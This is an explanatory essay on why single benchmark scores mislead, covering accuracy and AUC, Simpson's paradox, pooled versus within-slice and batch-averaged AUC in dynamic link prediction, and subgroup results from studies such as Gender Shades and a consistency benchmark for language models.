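# Why a single summary score misleads in machine-learning benchmarks, and how to report results by subgroup and time period

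## What a benchmark score is and how it is calculated

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machine-learning models. Its builders collect cases with known answers, set a rule for scoring a model's output, and publish a table of results. The table usually ranks models by a single number, such as the share of cases each got right. Researchers cite these tables as evidence of progress, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy. But the number summarizes thousands of cases that may have little in common. A model with a high overall score may still do badly for one group of people, on one kind of task or in one month of the year, and readers can't see this from the table.

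Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to a funding problem at DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded projects that promised large advances in machine translation and computer vision, but it had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it turned to narrow, concrete problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for testing them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the method as splitting the data in two, letting researchers do anything with the training part, and ranking the models on the test part.

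### From single cases to a ranking

A benchmark in Freiesleben and Zezulka's account has four parts: a learning problem, which states what the model has to predict; a dataset with a fixed split; a metric; and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, an old and now very easy benchmark in which the model has to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Each test image is an *instance*, or one test case on which a model gets a score. If the image shows a 7 and the model answers 7, the score for that instance is 1; for any other answer it is 0. The model's *accuracy* is the sum of these scores divided by the number of images. Accuracy is the simplest example of an *aggregate metric*, one number that summarises a model's results over many instances. The leaderboard ranks models by this number. Current methods reach about 99.87 percent on MNIST, or about 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test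 images. The percentage doesn't show whether those mistakes are scattered at random or are mostly badly written 4s.

The score for an instance need not record whether an answer is right or wrong. On LMArena, a popular leaderboard for language models, users read two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns the votes into a ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models and found that about 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming and software. The ranking therefore depends on who submits the prompts as well as on the models.

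A *slice* is a part of the test data that shares some stated property. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, define it by the values of one or more features, such as men who live in Germany. The property can also be a date, so the test cases from March form a slice. The researchers give the example of a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They score it by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives more probability to the wrong answer. A perfect model gets 0, and one that always gives each answer a 50% chance gets 0.69. The census model's loss was 0.35 over everyone, 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

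According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the overall score can be treated as an estimate of the model's average error on new cases if three conditions hold: the test data are independent of the models, so no one has trained on them; there are enough test instances; and the instances are independent draws from one unchanging source ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Handwritten digits from many writers come fairly close to meeting the last condition. Other kinds of data do not, and changing networks are particularly far from it.

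### Accuracy, AUC and two relatives

Accuracy requires yes-or-no answers, but many models output a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as yes. Suppose a model scores six payments for fraud. The three fraudulent payments (the positives) get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three legitimate ones (the negatives) get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the model is right on four of the six, since it misses the fraud at 0.4 and flags the legitimate payment at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.35, the same model is right on five because it also catches the fraud at 0.4.

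The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids the choice. It compares every positive with every negative and counts how often the positive has the higher score:

| Positive's score | Against 0.7 | Against 0.3 | Against 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | win | win | win |
| 0.6 | loss | win | win |
| 0.4 | loss | win | win |

The positives win 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. In general:

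AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of positives × number of negatives)

*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) equivalently describes the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The name refers to the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives above the threshold against the share of negatives above it as the threshold moves from high to low. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that this area and the count of pairs are the same quantity, with ties given half credit. It also defines a score for each positive, the fraction of negatives that it outranks. In the example, those fractions are 1, 2/3 and 2/3, and their average is again 0.78. AUC is therefore an average over instances, as accuracy is, though this is less obvious.

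AUC does not depend on the decision threshold or on how rare the positives are. The formula in *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC* (2018) shows that only the order of the scores matters, so a model whose scores are all far too high can still have a perfect AUC. If each honest payment in the example is replaced by 100 with the same score, the positives win 700 of 900 pairs and the AUC is still 0.78. But an investigator working down the ranked list now finds one fraud and then 100 false alarms before the next. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a model that calls every payment honest is right on 300 of 303. Junuthula, Xu and Devabhaktuni (2016), in *Evaluating Link Prediction Accuracy on Dynamic Networks with Added and Removed Edges*, warn against using accuracy on such imbalanced data for this reason.

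*Average precision* does depend on how rare positives are. It is calculated by finding, at each positive in the ranked list, the share of entries so far that are positives, then averaging those shares. It is 0.81 for the six payments and falls to 0.35 with the extra honest payments. *Mean reciprocal rank* suits tests with one true answer per question. It is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the true answer's rank in the list sorted by score, so ranks 1 (the best), 2 and 3 count as 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

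The choice among these metrics can determine which model ranks first. Junuthula and colleagues compared four methods of predicting which Facebook users would post on each other's walls. TS-Katz had the highest AUC, 0.879, compared with 0.780 for TS-Adj, a simple method. But TS-Adj scored higher than TS-Katz, 0.239 to 0.077, on the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric closely related to average precision.

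### Networks that change over time

Predictions of that kind concern a *dynamic graph*, a network recorded as a stream of timed events. *Foundations and modelling of dynamic networks using Dynamic Graph Neural Networks* (Skarding, Gabrys and Musial, 2020) uses e-mail to illustrate networks whose links are nearly instantaneous. In a company's e-mail network, each employee is a *node*, each pair who have corresponded is an *edge*, and each message is an *event* with a sender, receiver and time. The same edge can carry many events. *Exploring the Performance of Continuous-Time Dynamic Link Prediction Algorithms* (Romero, Buyl and colleagues, 2024) includes e-mail data from the energy company Enron among its test networks. The Enron data covers three years and has 184 nodes, 3,125 edges and 125,235 events, or about 40 messages for each pair who corresponded.

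*Dynamic link prediction* is the task of using past events to score how likely each pair of nodes is to interact at a given time. If the events are messages, a good model gives a higher score to a message that somebody sent at 9:02 on Monday than to possible messages that nobody sent then.

A test of forecasting must use events that happened after the training events. A random split would let a model train on Thursday's mail and then be tested on Wednesday's. Evaluators therefore sort the events by time before splitting them. *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues, 2023) uses the first 70 percent for training, the next 15 percent for validation, where developers tune their settings, and the last 15 percent for the test. Romero and colleagues split the events once, at the point where 15 percent of them remain. The time that separates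 training events from test events is called the *cutoff time*. *TGB 2.0* (Gastinger, Huang and colleagues) adds the rule that events with the same timestamp must all fall on the same side of a split.

Huang and colleagues let a model use test events from after the cutoff as input if they happened before the prediction it is making, much as a mail system in use would have access to yesterday's messages, but the model may not update its learned parameters in response.

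### Why evaluators sample the negatives

An e-mail archive records the messages people sent but not the ones they didn't send. *TemporalGraphLLM* (2026) describes the same gap in temporal graph data generally, where the positives are recorded but someone has to make up the negatives. A negative is an invented event with the same time as a real one but a different sender, receiver or both. The sender and receiver in a negative may well have written to each other before. *StreamTab* (2026) stresses that recognising that two nodes have interacted before is a different task from predicting that they will interact now.

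An exhaustive comparison would compare each real event with every pair that could have interacted at that moment. Enron's 184 people form 184 × 183 = 33,672 pairs of a sender and a receiver. The last 15 percent of events contains nearly 19,000 messages, so comparing them all would take more than 600 million scores, which is a lot of computation but feasible. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so doubling the staff quadruples the work. Romero and colleagues consider exhaustive comparison intractable even at a few thousand nodes. The network with the most nodes in Gastinger and colleagues' collection, from the software site GitHub, has almost 5.9 million nodes, which would form about 34 trillion pairs per event if every node could link to every other.

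Evaluators therefore draw a few negatives for each positive, a step known as *negative sampling*. Researchers have commonly drawn just one. Huang and colleagues draw several, rank the true event among them, and score the result by mean reciprocal rank. They choose the number of negatives for each dataset by balancing completeness against running time. The rule for drawing negatives has a large effect on the score.

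Sampling is not always necessary. If the sender is fixed and only the receiver has to be predicted, the number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of nodes, not its square. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, ranked the true receiver against every possible one on four widely used datasets. With just under 1,000 candidates, this took about 5 milliseconds per event. They recommend using this full ranking as the main evidence wherever the list of receivers is fixed and short enough to rank in full. They do not extend the timing to lists of millions.

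### Why network events are not independent draws

The digit in one MNIST test image is almost no help in predicting the digit in the next. E-mails in a thread are related, because a question produces a reply and the reply produces another question. Forty messages in one thread are therefore much weaker evidence about a model than forty messages between strangers. Junuthula and colleagues measured how far pairs of users are from being identically distributed, in data on 1,330 Facebook users divided into 90-day periods. Almost 80 percent of the links in a period joined two people who had already interacted. The chance of a link was over 30 times higher for such a pair than for two people who had never interacted but shared a contact, and over 300 times higher than for pairs further apart. A test that pools all these pairs mixes very easy predictions with very hard ones.

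Nodes also differ from one another, and the same node differs from week to week. In *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an interaction into two steps, deciding to act and then choosing whom to act on. For example, account A has sent money to B many times but has long been idle, while C has rarely paid D but has recently been sending transfers rapidly. A model that relies on the strength of past ties will rank A's payment first and underrate C's. To capture the first step, they fitted a formula with fewer than 20 parameters that ignores the receiver and estimates how likely a sender is to act now from its recent events. Under one of the harder ways of choosing negatives, the formula beat two full-scale models on four of five datasets.

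For data that arrive in sequence, Freiesleben and Zezulka allow a weaker condition than i.i.d., for instance that the statistical pattern stays the same over time. Real networks often violate this condition too. One of Romero and colleagues' datasets contains messages between university students from April to October 2004, and activity drops during the holiday break, shortly before the cutoff time. On Wikipedia, where the events are page edits, most nodes and edges are active only briefly, so what a model has learned about them soon goes out of date. Romero and colleagues conclude that prediction performance is likely to vary substantially with the node, the edge and the time interval.

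## How an average hides differences and can reverse a comparison

A benchmark score that averages over instances is also an average over slices, as long as the slices don't overlap and together cover the whole test set. For accuracy:

overall accuracy = sum over slices of (slice's share of the test data × accuracy on that slice)

Suppose a test set has 900 photos taken by day and 100 taken at night, and two models have to name the object in each photo.

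| | Day photos (900) | Night photos (100) | All photos (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 right (90%) | 40 right (40%) | 850 right (85%) |
| Model B | 756 right (84%) | 94 right (94%) | 850 right (85%) |

A leaderboard would show A and B tied, but someone choosing a model for a night-time security camera could expect 94 percent accuracy from B and only 40 percent from A.

The tie depends on the mix of photos the benchmark builders chose. A leads by 6 points on day photos and trails by 54 on night photos, so the differences cancel when day photos are nine times as common as night photos. With the same models, B would win by 89 percent to 65 on a test set split evenly, and A would win by 89.5 percent to 84.1 on one with 99 day photos for every night photo.

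The same identity holds for any metric that gives each instance its own score. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes such metrics from AUC, which is calculated from pairs of instances. In *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, Sudjianto and Liu (2025) write out the identity for log loss and for the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

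### Simpson's paradox

The identity implies that if one model has higher accuracy than another on every slice of the same test, it also has higher accuracy overall. Both averages use the same weights, so this holds however uneven the slices are.

It stops being true when the models take tests with different mixes. Suppose A is better than B on both easy and hard items, but A's test is mostly hard and B's is mostly easy:

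| | Easy items | Hard items | Share of easy items in its test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 90% | 86% |

B now appears to be ahead by 19 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In a well-known medical case, open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than closed procedures on both small stones (93 percent against 87) and large stones (73 percent against 69), but closed procedures had the higher success rate overall (83 percent against 78). Doctors had used open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

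A model's overall score lies between its lowest and highest slice scores. If A beats B on every slice, B can therefore come out ahead overall only when A's worst slice score is below B's best. In the table, A's 60 percent on hard items is well below B's 90 percent on easy ones, so a reversal is possible. If A had scored 91 percent on hard items, B could not have come out ahead, whatever mix of easy and hard items each model was tested on.

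Benchmark comparisons meet these conditions fairly easily. Two research groups may each draw their own sample of test questions. If a model runs out of time on the hardest questions and evaluators drop the ones it didn't answer, its score comes from an easier test. A company may compare last winter's results for an old model with this summer's results for its replacement.

Applying the same weights to both models fixes this and requires only the slice scores. With 20 percent easy items, A's overall accuracy would be 67 percent and B's 58 percent. With 90 percent easy items, A's would be 91.5 percent and B's 86 percent. This corrects only for the property that defines the slices. If the two tests also differed in something else that affects difficulty, such as question length, the corrected comparison could still be wrong.

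### Why AUC lacks this protection

AUC is the average, over all positives, of the fraction of negatives that each positive outranks. Those negatives come from every slice, so a positive's contribution to AUC doesn't depend on its own slice alone.

*Pooled AUC* uses every pair of a positive and a negative in the test set. *Within-slice AUC* uses only pairs in which both come from the same slice. The pooled figure therefore includes many comparisons that no within-slice figure covers. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, showed how the parts fit together. Sudjianto and Liu later derived the same result and described it as the first formal decomposition, but Kallus and Zhou had published it six years earlier:

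pooled AUC = sum over all i and j of w(i, j) × AUC(i, j)

w(i, j) = (positives in slice i × negatives in slice j) ÷ (all positives × all negatives)

Here AUC(i, j) is the chance that a random positive from slice i scores above a random negative from slice j. When i and j are the same, it is the within-slice AUC.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will get worse overnight. In intensive care, 90 patients get worse (the positives) and 10 don't. On the general ward, 10 get worse and 90 don't. Model C uses only the patient's ward, giving everyone in intensive care the same high score and everyone on the general ward the same low one. Model D ranks the patients perfectly within each ward, but scores everyone on the general ward above everyone in intensive care.

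| Positives from | Negatives from | Share of pairs | AUC, model C | AUC, model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Intensive care | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intensive care | General ward | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| General ward | Intensive care | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| General ward | General ward | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All | All | 1.00 | **0.90** | **0.19** |

Model D scores higher than the other model on both wards, 1.0 to 0.5, but lower when the wards are pooled, 0.19 to 0.90. This reversal happens even though both models scored the same 200 patients, whereas a reversal in accuracy would require a different mix of patients for each model.

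This happens because only 18 percent of the pairs join two patients from the same ward. That share shrinks as the number of slices grows. With K slices of equal size and the same proportion of positives, 1/K of the pairs fall within a slice, which is 2 percent for 50 slices.

A pooled AUC close to 1 guarantees very little about a small slice. A slice with 1 percent of the positives and 1 percent of the negatives has a weight of 1 percent in overall accuracy, but positive-negative pairs within the slice make up only 0.01 percent of the pairs in the pooled AUC. A model could rank every negative in that slice above every positive in it and still have a pooled AUC of 0.9999. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes that a pooled AUC of exactly 1 does guarantee a perfect ordering within every group and between groups.

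Kallus and Zhou also divide only the positives into groups and compare each group with all the negatives. The pooled AUC is then the mean of the group results, weighted by each group's share of the positives. In the hospital, C gets 0.95 for intensive-care positives and 0.45 for general-ward positives, while D gets 0.10 and 1.0. D no longer appears to win in every group, and C has the higher pooled AUC because intensive care carries 90 percent of the weight. A model that wins in every group under this method must also win on pooled AUC on the same test set.

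### How often this happens with real data

Kallus and Zhou tested the decomposition on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called the tool racially biased because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The company replied, among other things, that the tool's AUC was similar within each group. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the data, which covered 6,167 people, and measured how well it separated people who did not reoffend within two years from people who committed a violent offence.

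In comparisons within each racial group, the model looked slightly better for Black defendants, with an AUC of 0.737 against 0.701 for white defendants. In comparisons between groups, it rated a Black person who did not reoffend as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60 percent of the time, but rated a white person who did not reoffend as safer than a Black violent reoffender 81 percent of the time. When Kallus and Zhou compared non-reoffenders from each group with all the violent reoffenders, the order reversed, with an AUC of 0.698 for Black defendants and 0.781 for white defendants. A second algorithm, designed to optimise rankings, gave nearly the same figures.

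That case concerns one model and two groups of people. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, ask when a comparison between two sets of scores can reverse. Their theoretical answer is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rule a reversal out by checking slices. In one of their constructions there are three tasks, and half the cases in each are positives. One scoring method orders every task perfectly but puts all of task 2 above task 1, and all of task 3 above both. Its pooled AUC is:

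½ + ½ × (sum of the squared shares of the tasks)

The rival method has an AUC of 0.71 on any mix of tasks. The perfect orderer has an AUC of 1.0 on each task and at least 0.75 on any mix of two, so it beats the rival in all of those comparisons. On an equal mix of all three tasks, its AUC falls to 0.67 and it loses. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that similar cases exist for any larger number of tasks, so even checking every possible mix of all but one task isn't enough to tell which method will win on a mix of all of them.

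Their results on real data are less alarming. They reanalysed 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks: academic subjects, conversations about a text, school mathematics and trivia. The data included 35 methods of estimating the model's uncertainty about each answer. A good method gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones, and AUC measures how often a method does this. The researchers had set aside about half of the answers to confirm their findings. On this half, one method beat another on all four tasks in 239 comparisons. In 66 of those comparisons, some mix of the tasks would make the losing method the winner.

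For instance, one method uses the probability the model gave its answer, and another measures agreement among several sampled answers. The probability method won on each of the four tasks by at least 0.014. It also won by 0.080 on an equal mix of the tasks, but lost by 0.079 on a different mix.

The figure of 66 needs care because the researchers searched all possible mixes, including ones that no benchmark would use. Many reversals also depended on how strictly answers were marked. Of the 62 reversals found in one half of the data, only 13 held up in the confirmation half under all three marking rules. Every reversal was visible with just two tasks, so the harder three-task case did not arise.

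Much of the problem came from the scale of the scores. When the researchers converted each method's scores to ranks within each task before pooling, all 66 reversals disappeared. They also prove that if each method's scores have the same distribution in every group, a method that wins within every group must win on every mix of groups. However, the conversion removes any real information about which tasks are harder, so the scores no longer reflect, for example, that the model is less reliable at mathematics than at trivia.

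Reversals were rarer in images. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four measures of an image classifier's confidence on photos with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one measure won on all four kinds of damage, and all 15 wins held on every possible mix. When the photos were divided into 15 narrower kinds of damage, one measure won on every kind in 14 comparisons. Ten of those wins held on every mix, one reversed and three remained undecided. The study tested only one classifier, so it is weak evidence about images in general, but it does show that a measure that wins on every slice often wins on every mix too.

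### Which AUC to use

The right figure depends on which cases people need to rank against each other. A nurse deciding whom to check first on the general ward compares only that ward's patients. Model D would give her a perfect list, and C would be no help. An emergency team that covers both wards from one list needs comparisons between wards. Of the first 100 patients on C's list, 90 will get worse, compared with only 10 of the first 100 on D's. Movahhedrad and colleagues likewise recommend averaging the within-task AUCs if people use the rankings only within each task, and using the pooled AUC if one score ranks cases from different tasks together.

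Even the emergency team could easily misread C's pooled AUC of 0.90 as evidence that the model can tell one patient from another, when its scores reflect only which ward is more dangerous. A useful check is to calculate the pooled AUC of a model whose only input is the slice. A new model that also scored 0.90 here would have shown no improvement over predicting from the ward alone. D's fault, by contrast, is simple to fix. Subtracting a large enough constant from its general-ward scores would raise its pooled AUC from 0.19 to 0.99, because only the 100 pairs of a general-ward positive and an intensive-care negative would then be in the wrong order.

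Within-slice AUCs can also mislead when compared between groups. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) explains that AUC averages a model's performance over many cutoffs, giving more weight to cutoffs where the group has more scores. AUCs for groups with different score distributions therefore emphasise different cutoffs. But a policy such as detaining every defendant with a score above 7 uses one cutoff for everyone, and that cutoff may fall near the top of one group's scores and in the middle of another's. The paper proposes using the same weights for both groups. The most direct way is to use only the policy's cutoff and, within each group, subtract the share of non-reoffenders who would be detained from the share of reoffenders who would be.

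Scoring a group's examples together with examples from the full test set can also mislead. Pinned AUC, for example, is the AUC on this combined set. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) breaks it down into a weighted average of four AUCs, whose weights depend on how many positives and negatives the group has. Two groups can therefore get different pinned AUCs even if the model handles them equally well.

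### Pooled and batch-averaged AUC

Papers on dynamic link prediction use "AUC" for two different quantities. The software usually processes the test events in *batches*, which are runs of consecutive events. Some researchers calculate an AUC for each batch and report the average. Others calculate one pooled AUC from the scores in all the batches.

Romero and colleagues average over batches of 200 events, on the grounds that scores from different time spans may not be comparable. Rezaee, Ziabakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *FOS*, average over batches of 300 events in a network that links two fields of research when a paper covers both. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation*, instead pool the scores from the whole test set and state that they do not average over batches.

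A pooled AUC compares far more pairs than a batch average does. Romero and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use a dataset of 59,835 messages between university students, test on roughly the last 15 percent, and draw one negative for each real message. That gives about 9,000 test messages, or 45 batches of 200. Only about 2 percent of the pairs in a pooled AUC fall within a single batch. The other 98 percent count toward the figure that Wang and colleagues report but not toward a batch average.

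The two figures can differ widely for the same predictions. Suppose a model orders every batch perfectly, but its scores drift upwards so quickly that every score in one batch is higher than every score in the batch before. Its batch-averaged AUC is 1. Each batch has equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the formula from the three-task example applies, and the pooled AUC is ½ + 1/90, or 0.51. Such extreme drift is unlikely, but milder drift would also lower this model's pooled AUC once some negatives scored above positives from earlier batches.

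The opposite error, where a model gets a high pooled AUC just by telling slices apart, can't come from batches in this test. Positives make up half of every batch, so a score based only on the batch gets an AUC of 0.5 by either method. Other slices could still cause it. If pairs who have written to each other before are more common among the positives than the negatives, a model can raise its pooled AUC a lot by scoring those pairs higher.

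A batch average suits an e-mail program that suggests recipients for the message someone is writing now, because the program ranks candidates against each other at a single moment. A pooled AUC is more relevant to a security system that applies the same threshold for months, because a score of 0.8 has to mean much the same in June as in January.

Batch averaging also makes the metric depend on batch size. If each batch held one real event and one negative, the average would be the share of real events that score higher than their own negative, counting ties as half. If one batch held the whole test set, the average would be the pooled AUC. Batches of 200 and 300 events fall between these extremes and compare different sets of pairs. Each batch normally counts equally in the average, although batches with the same number of events can cover very different lengths of time.

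Romero and colleagues' reason for averaging doesn't apply equally well to every dataset. In the network of research fields, all links from one year have the same date. The 2024 links, about 120,000 of them, fill some 400 batches, and averaging leaves out nearly all comparisons between links from that year. This may matter little if the links are in no particular order, because each batch would then resemble a random sample of the year.

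Small differences between models are the most likely to reverse when predictions are scored batch by batch instead of pooled. At the deepest setting Wang and colleagues tried on the student messages, their method had a pooled AUC of 94.47 percent and its closest rival, DyGFormer, had 94.14 percent. DyGFormer was already ahead on average precision, by 94.92 percent to 94.89 percent. Scoring the same predictions batch by batch could plausibly reverse the 0.33-point gap in AUC as well.

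## What broken-down results have shown about people, tasks and datasets

An average can hide large differences between slices, and only real results can show how large they are. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Science, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that aggregate metrics make it hard to predict how a system will behave in a particular situation. One of their examples is an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. Its developers could not easily explain why. A hospital that looked only at the average might replace its radiologists, but the missed cancers are a reason to use the system alongside them.

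Burnell and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems become more general, because benchmarks then have to cover more kinds of task, all combined in one average. They also point out that a score depends on the test instances as much as on the system, as with the day and night photos.

People often cite three different findings as if they were one. A *hidden weak slice* is a part of the test data on which a model does much worse than its average. A *changed ranking* means that the best model overall is not the best on some slice, or stops being the best when the slices are weighted differently. *Poor carry-over* means that results on one source of data do not predict results on another. A model can have a very weak slice and still outperform every other model there, so a hidden weak slice doesn't imply a changed ranking. A developer can also slice a test set in every possible way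 without learning how the model will do at a hospital that contributed no data to it.

### Groups of people

The best-known example of a hidden weak subgroup comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In April and May 2017, the researchers tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing skin types because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2 percent of Adience, another benchmark. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

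The table gives the percentage of faces that each program got wrong:

| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test set | 100 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Later accounts quote slightly different numbers because they draw on different rows of the original table. The paper's abstract pairs IBM's 34.7 percent for darker women with Face++'s 0.8 percent for lighter men, while Burnell and colleagues quote Face++'s figures for both groups, 34.5 and 0.8 percent. The original table's 6.0 percent error rate for Face++ on lighter women also looks wrong, because the published Face++ error rates for all women and for all lighter-skinned people each imply 9 to 10 percent. This doesn't affect the main result.

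Breaking the results down by gender or skin color alone would have shown only part of the problem. Microsoft's program was wrong for 10.7 percent of women and 12.9 percent of darker-skinned people, but for 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

Image quality could have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of consistently good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on anyone else. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though this result does not identify the cause.

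The ranking in the study also changed between subgroups, a result that gets less attention. Microsoft had the lowest error overall and on darker women, the group where it did worst. But Face++ did better on darker men, with an error of 0.7 percent against Microsoft's 6.0. The test included about 318 darker men, so the difference is roughly 2 mistakes against 19.

The overall figures depend heavily on which faces are tested. IJB-A is 59.4 percent lighter men and 4.4 percent darker women. If Microsoft's program had kept the same error rate in each group, its overall error on that mix would have been 2.2 percent instead of 6.3 percent.

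Buolamwini and Gebru could see the properties that defined their slices, but in medicine, often nobody has recorded the property that matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) gave the name *hidden stratification* to the presence of unrecognised subsets of cases that affect how well a model works. It arises because the labels are coarser than the diseases. Suppose one label covers every X-ray of a collapsed lung. Some of those patients already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and others have not yet been diagnosed. A model that learned to spot the tube would do well on the treated patients and could miss the undiagnosed ones, who most need help, while the score for the label as a whole stayed high.

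Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to look for such subsets. Experts can add the missing labels, reviewers can look for patterns in a model's errors, or an algorithm can group similar images without labels. They used these methods to find performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have. A model can therefore pass a check by age, sex and hospital and still fail on a group that none of those fields identifies.

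### Questions that are easy for people

Language models have weak slices too, and a leaderboard of ever harder questions is a poor place to look for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions that most people can answer in about a minute. In one question, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They wrote four variants of each, changing names, word order or layout but not the skill required, and called each question and its variants a family. They then kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. After a quality check, they cut one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts, or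 544 prompts.

The researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in all. For the same five models, this chance averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

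A single mistake lowers the stricter score a lot. Suppose a model gets three prompts in a family right on all six tries and the fourth right on five of the six. Its accuracy on the family is 23/24, or 96 percent. There are 15 ways to choose four of the fourth prompt's six tries, and only 5 leave out the mistake, so its consistency score for the family is 1/3.

The drop from about 97 percent to 86 therefore comes from scoring the same answers by a different rule, not from a hidden weak slice. The consistency score still contains information that accuracy lacks. If a model with the five leaders' average accuracy, 96.9 percent, made its mistakes at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 60 percent of the time. The actual figure of 86 percent means the mistakes cluster on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall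 to prompts that a model failed on every try, and the other half to prompts it got right only on some tries.

The weak slice appears when the consistency scores are split by type of task. These are the scores of four of the models, in percent:

| | Maths and algorithms (40 families) | Reasoning and language (18) | Spatial tasks (27) | Vision (51) | All (136) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
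| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 47.9 | 68.9 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is within a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on maths but 20 points behind it on vision. The order of the last two models also changes. Hydrogen is 10 points ahead of Fable on maths but more than 14 behind on vision. Their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in both categories, so this change in ranking is much less certain than the general weakness on vision.

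Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73 percent of them to errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and a second model attributed 72 percent to the same cause. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on maths, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. People, by contrast, did best on vision (84 percent) and worst on maths (76 percent) on the full set of 315 candidate questions. This is one reason the models' weakness is easy to overlook, since someone who sees a model solve a hard equation will naturally assume that it can also count objects.

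The 86 percent is a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had made a model fail. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final set right on one try, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy on the whole benchmark. Nobody tested how consistently people answer the variants.

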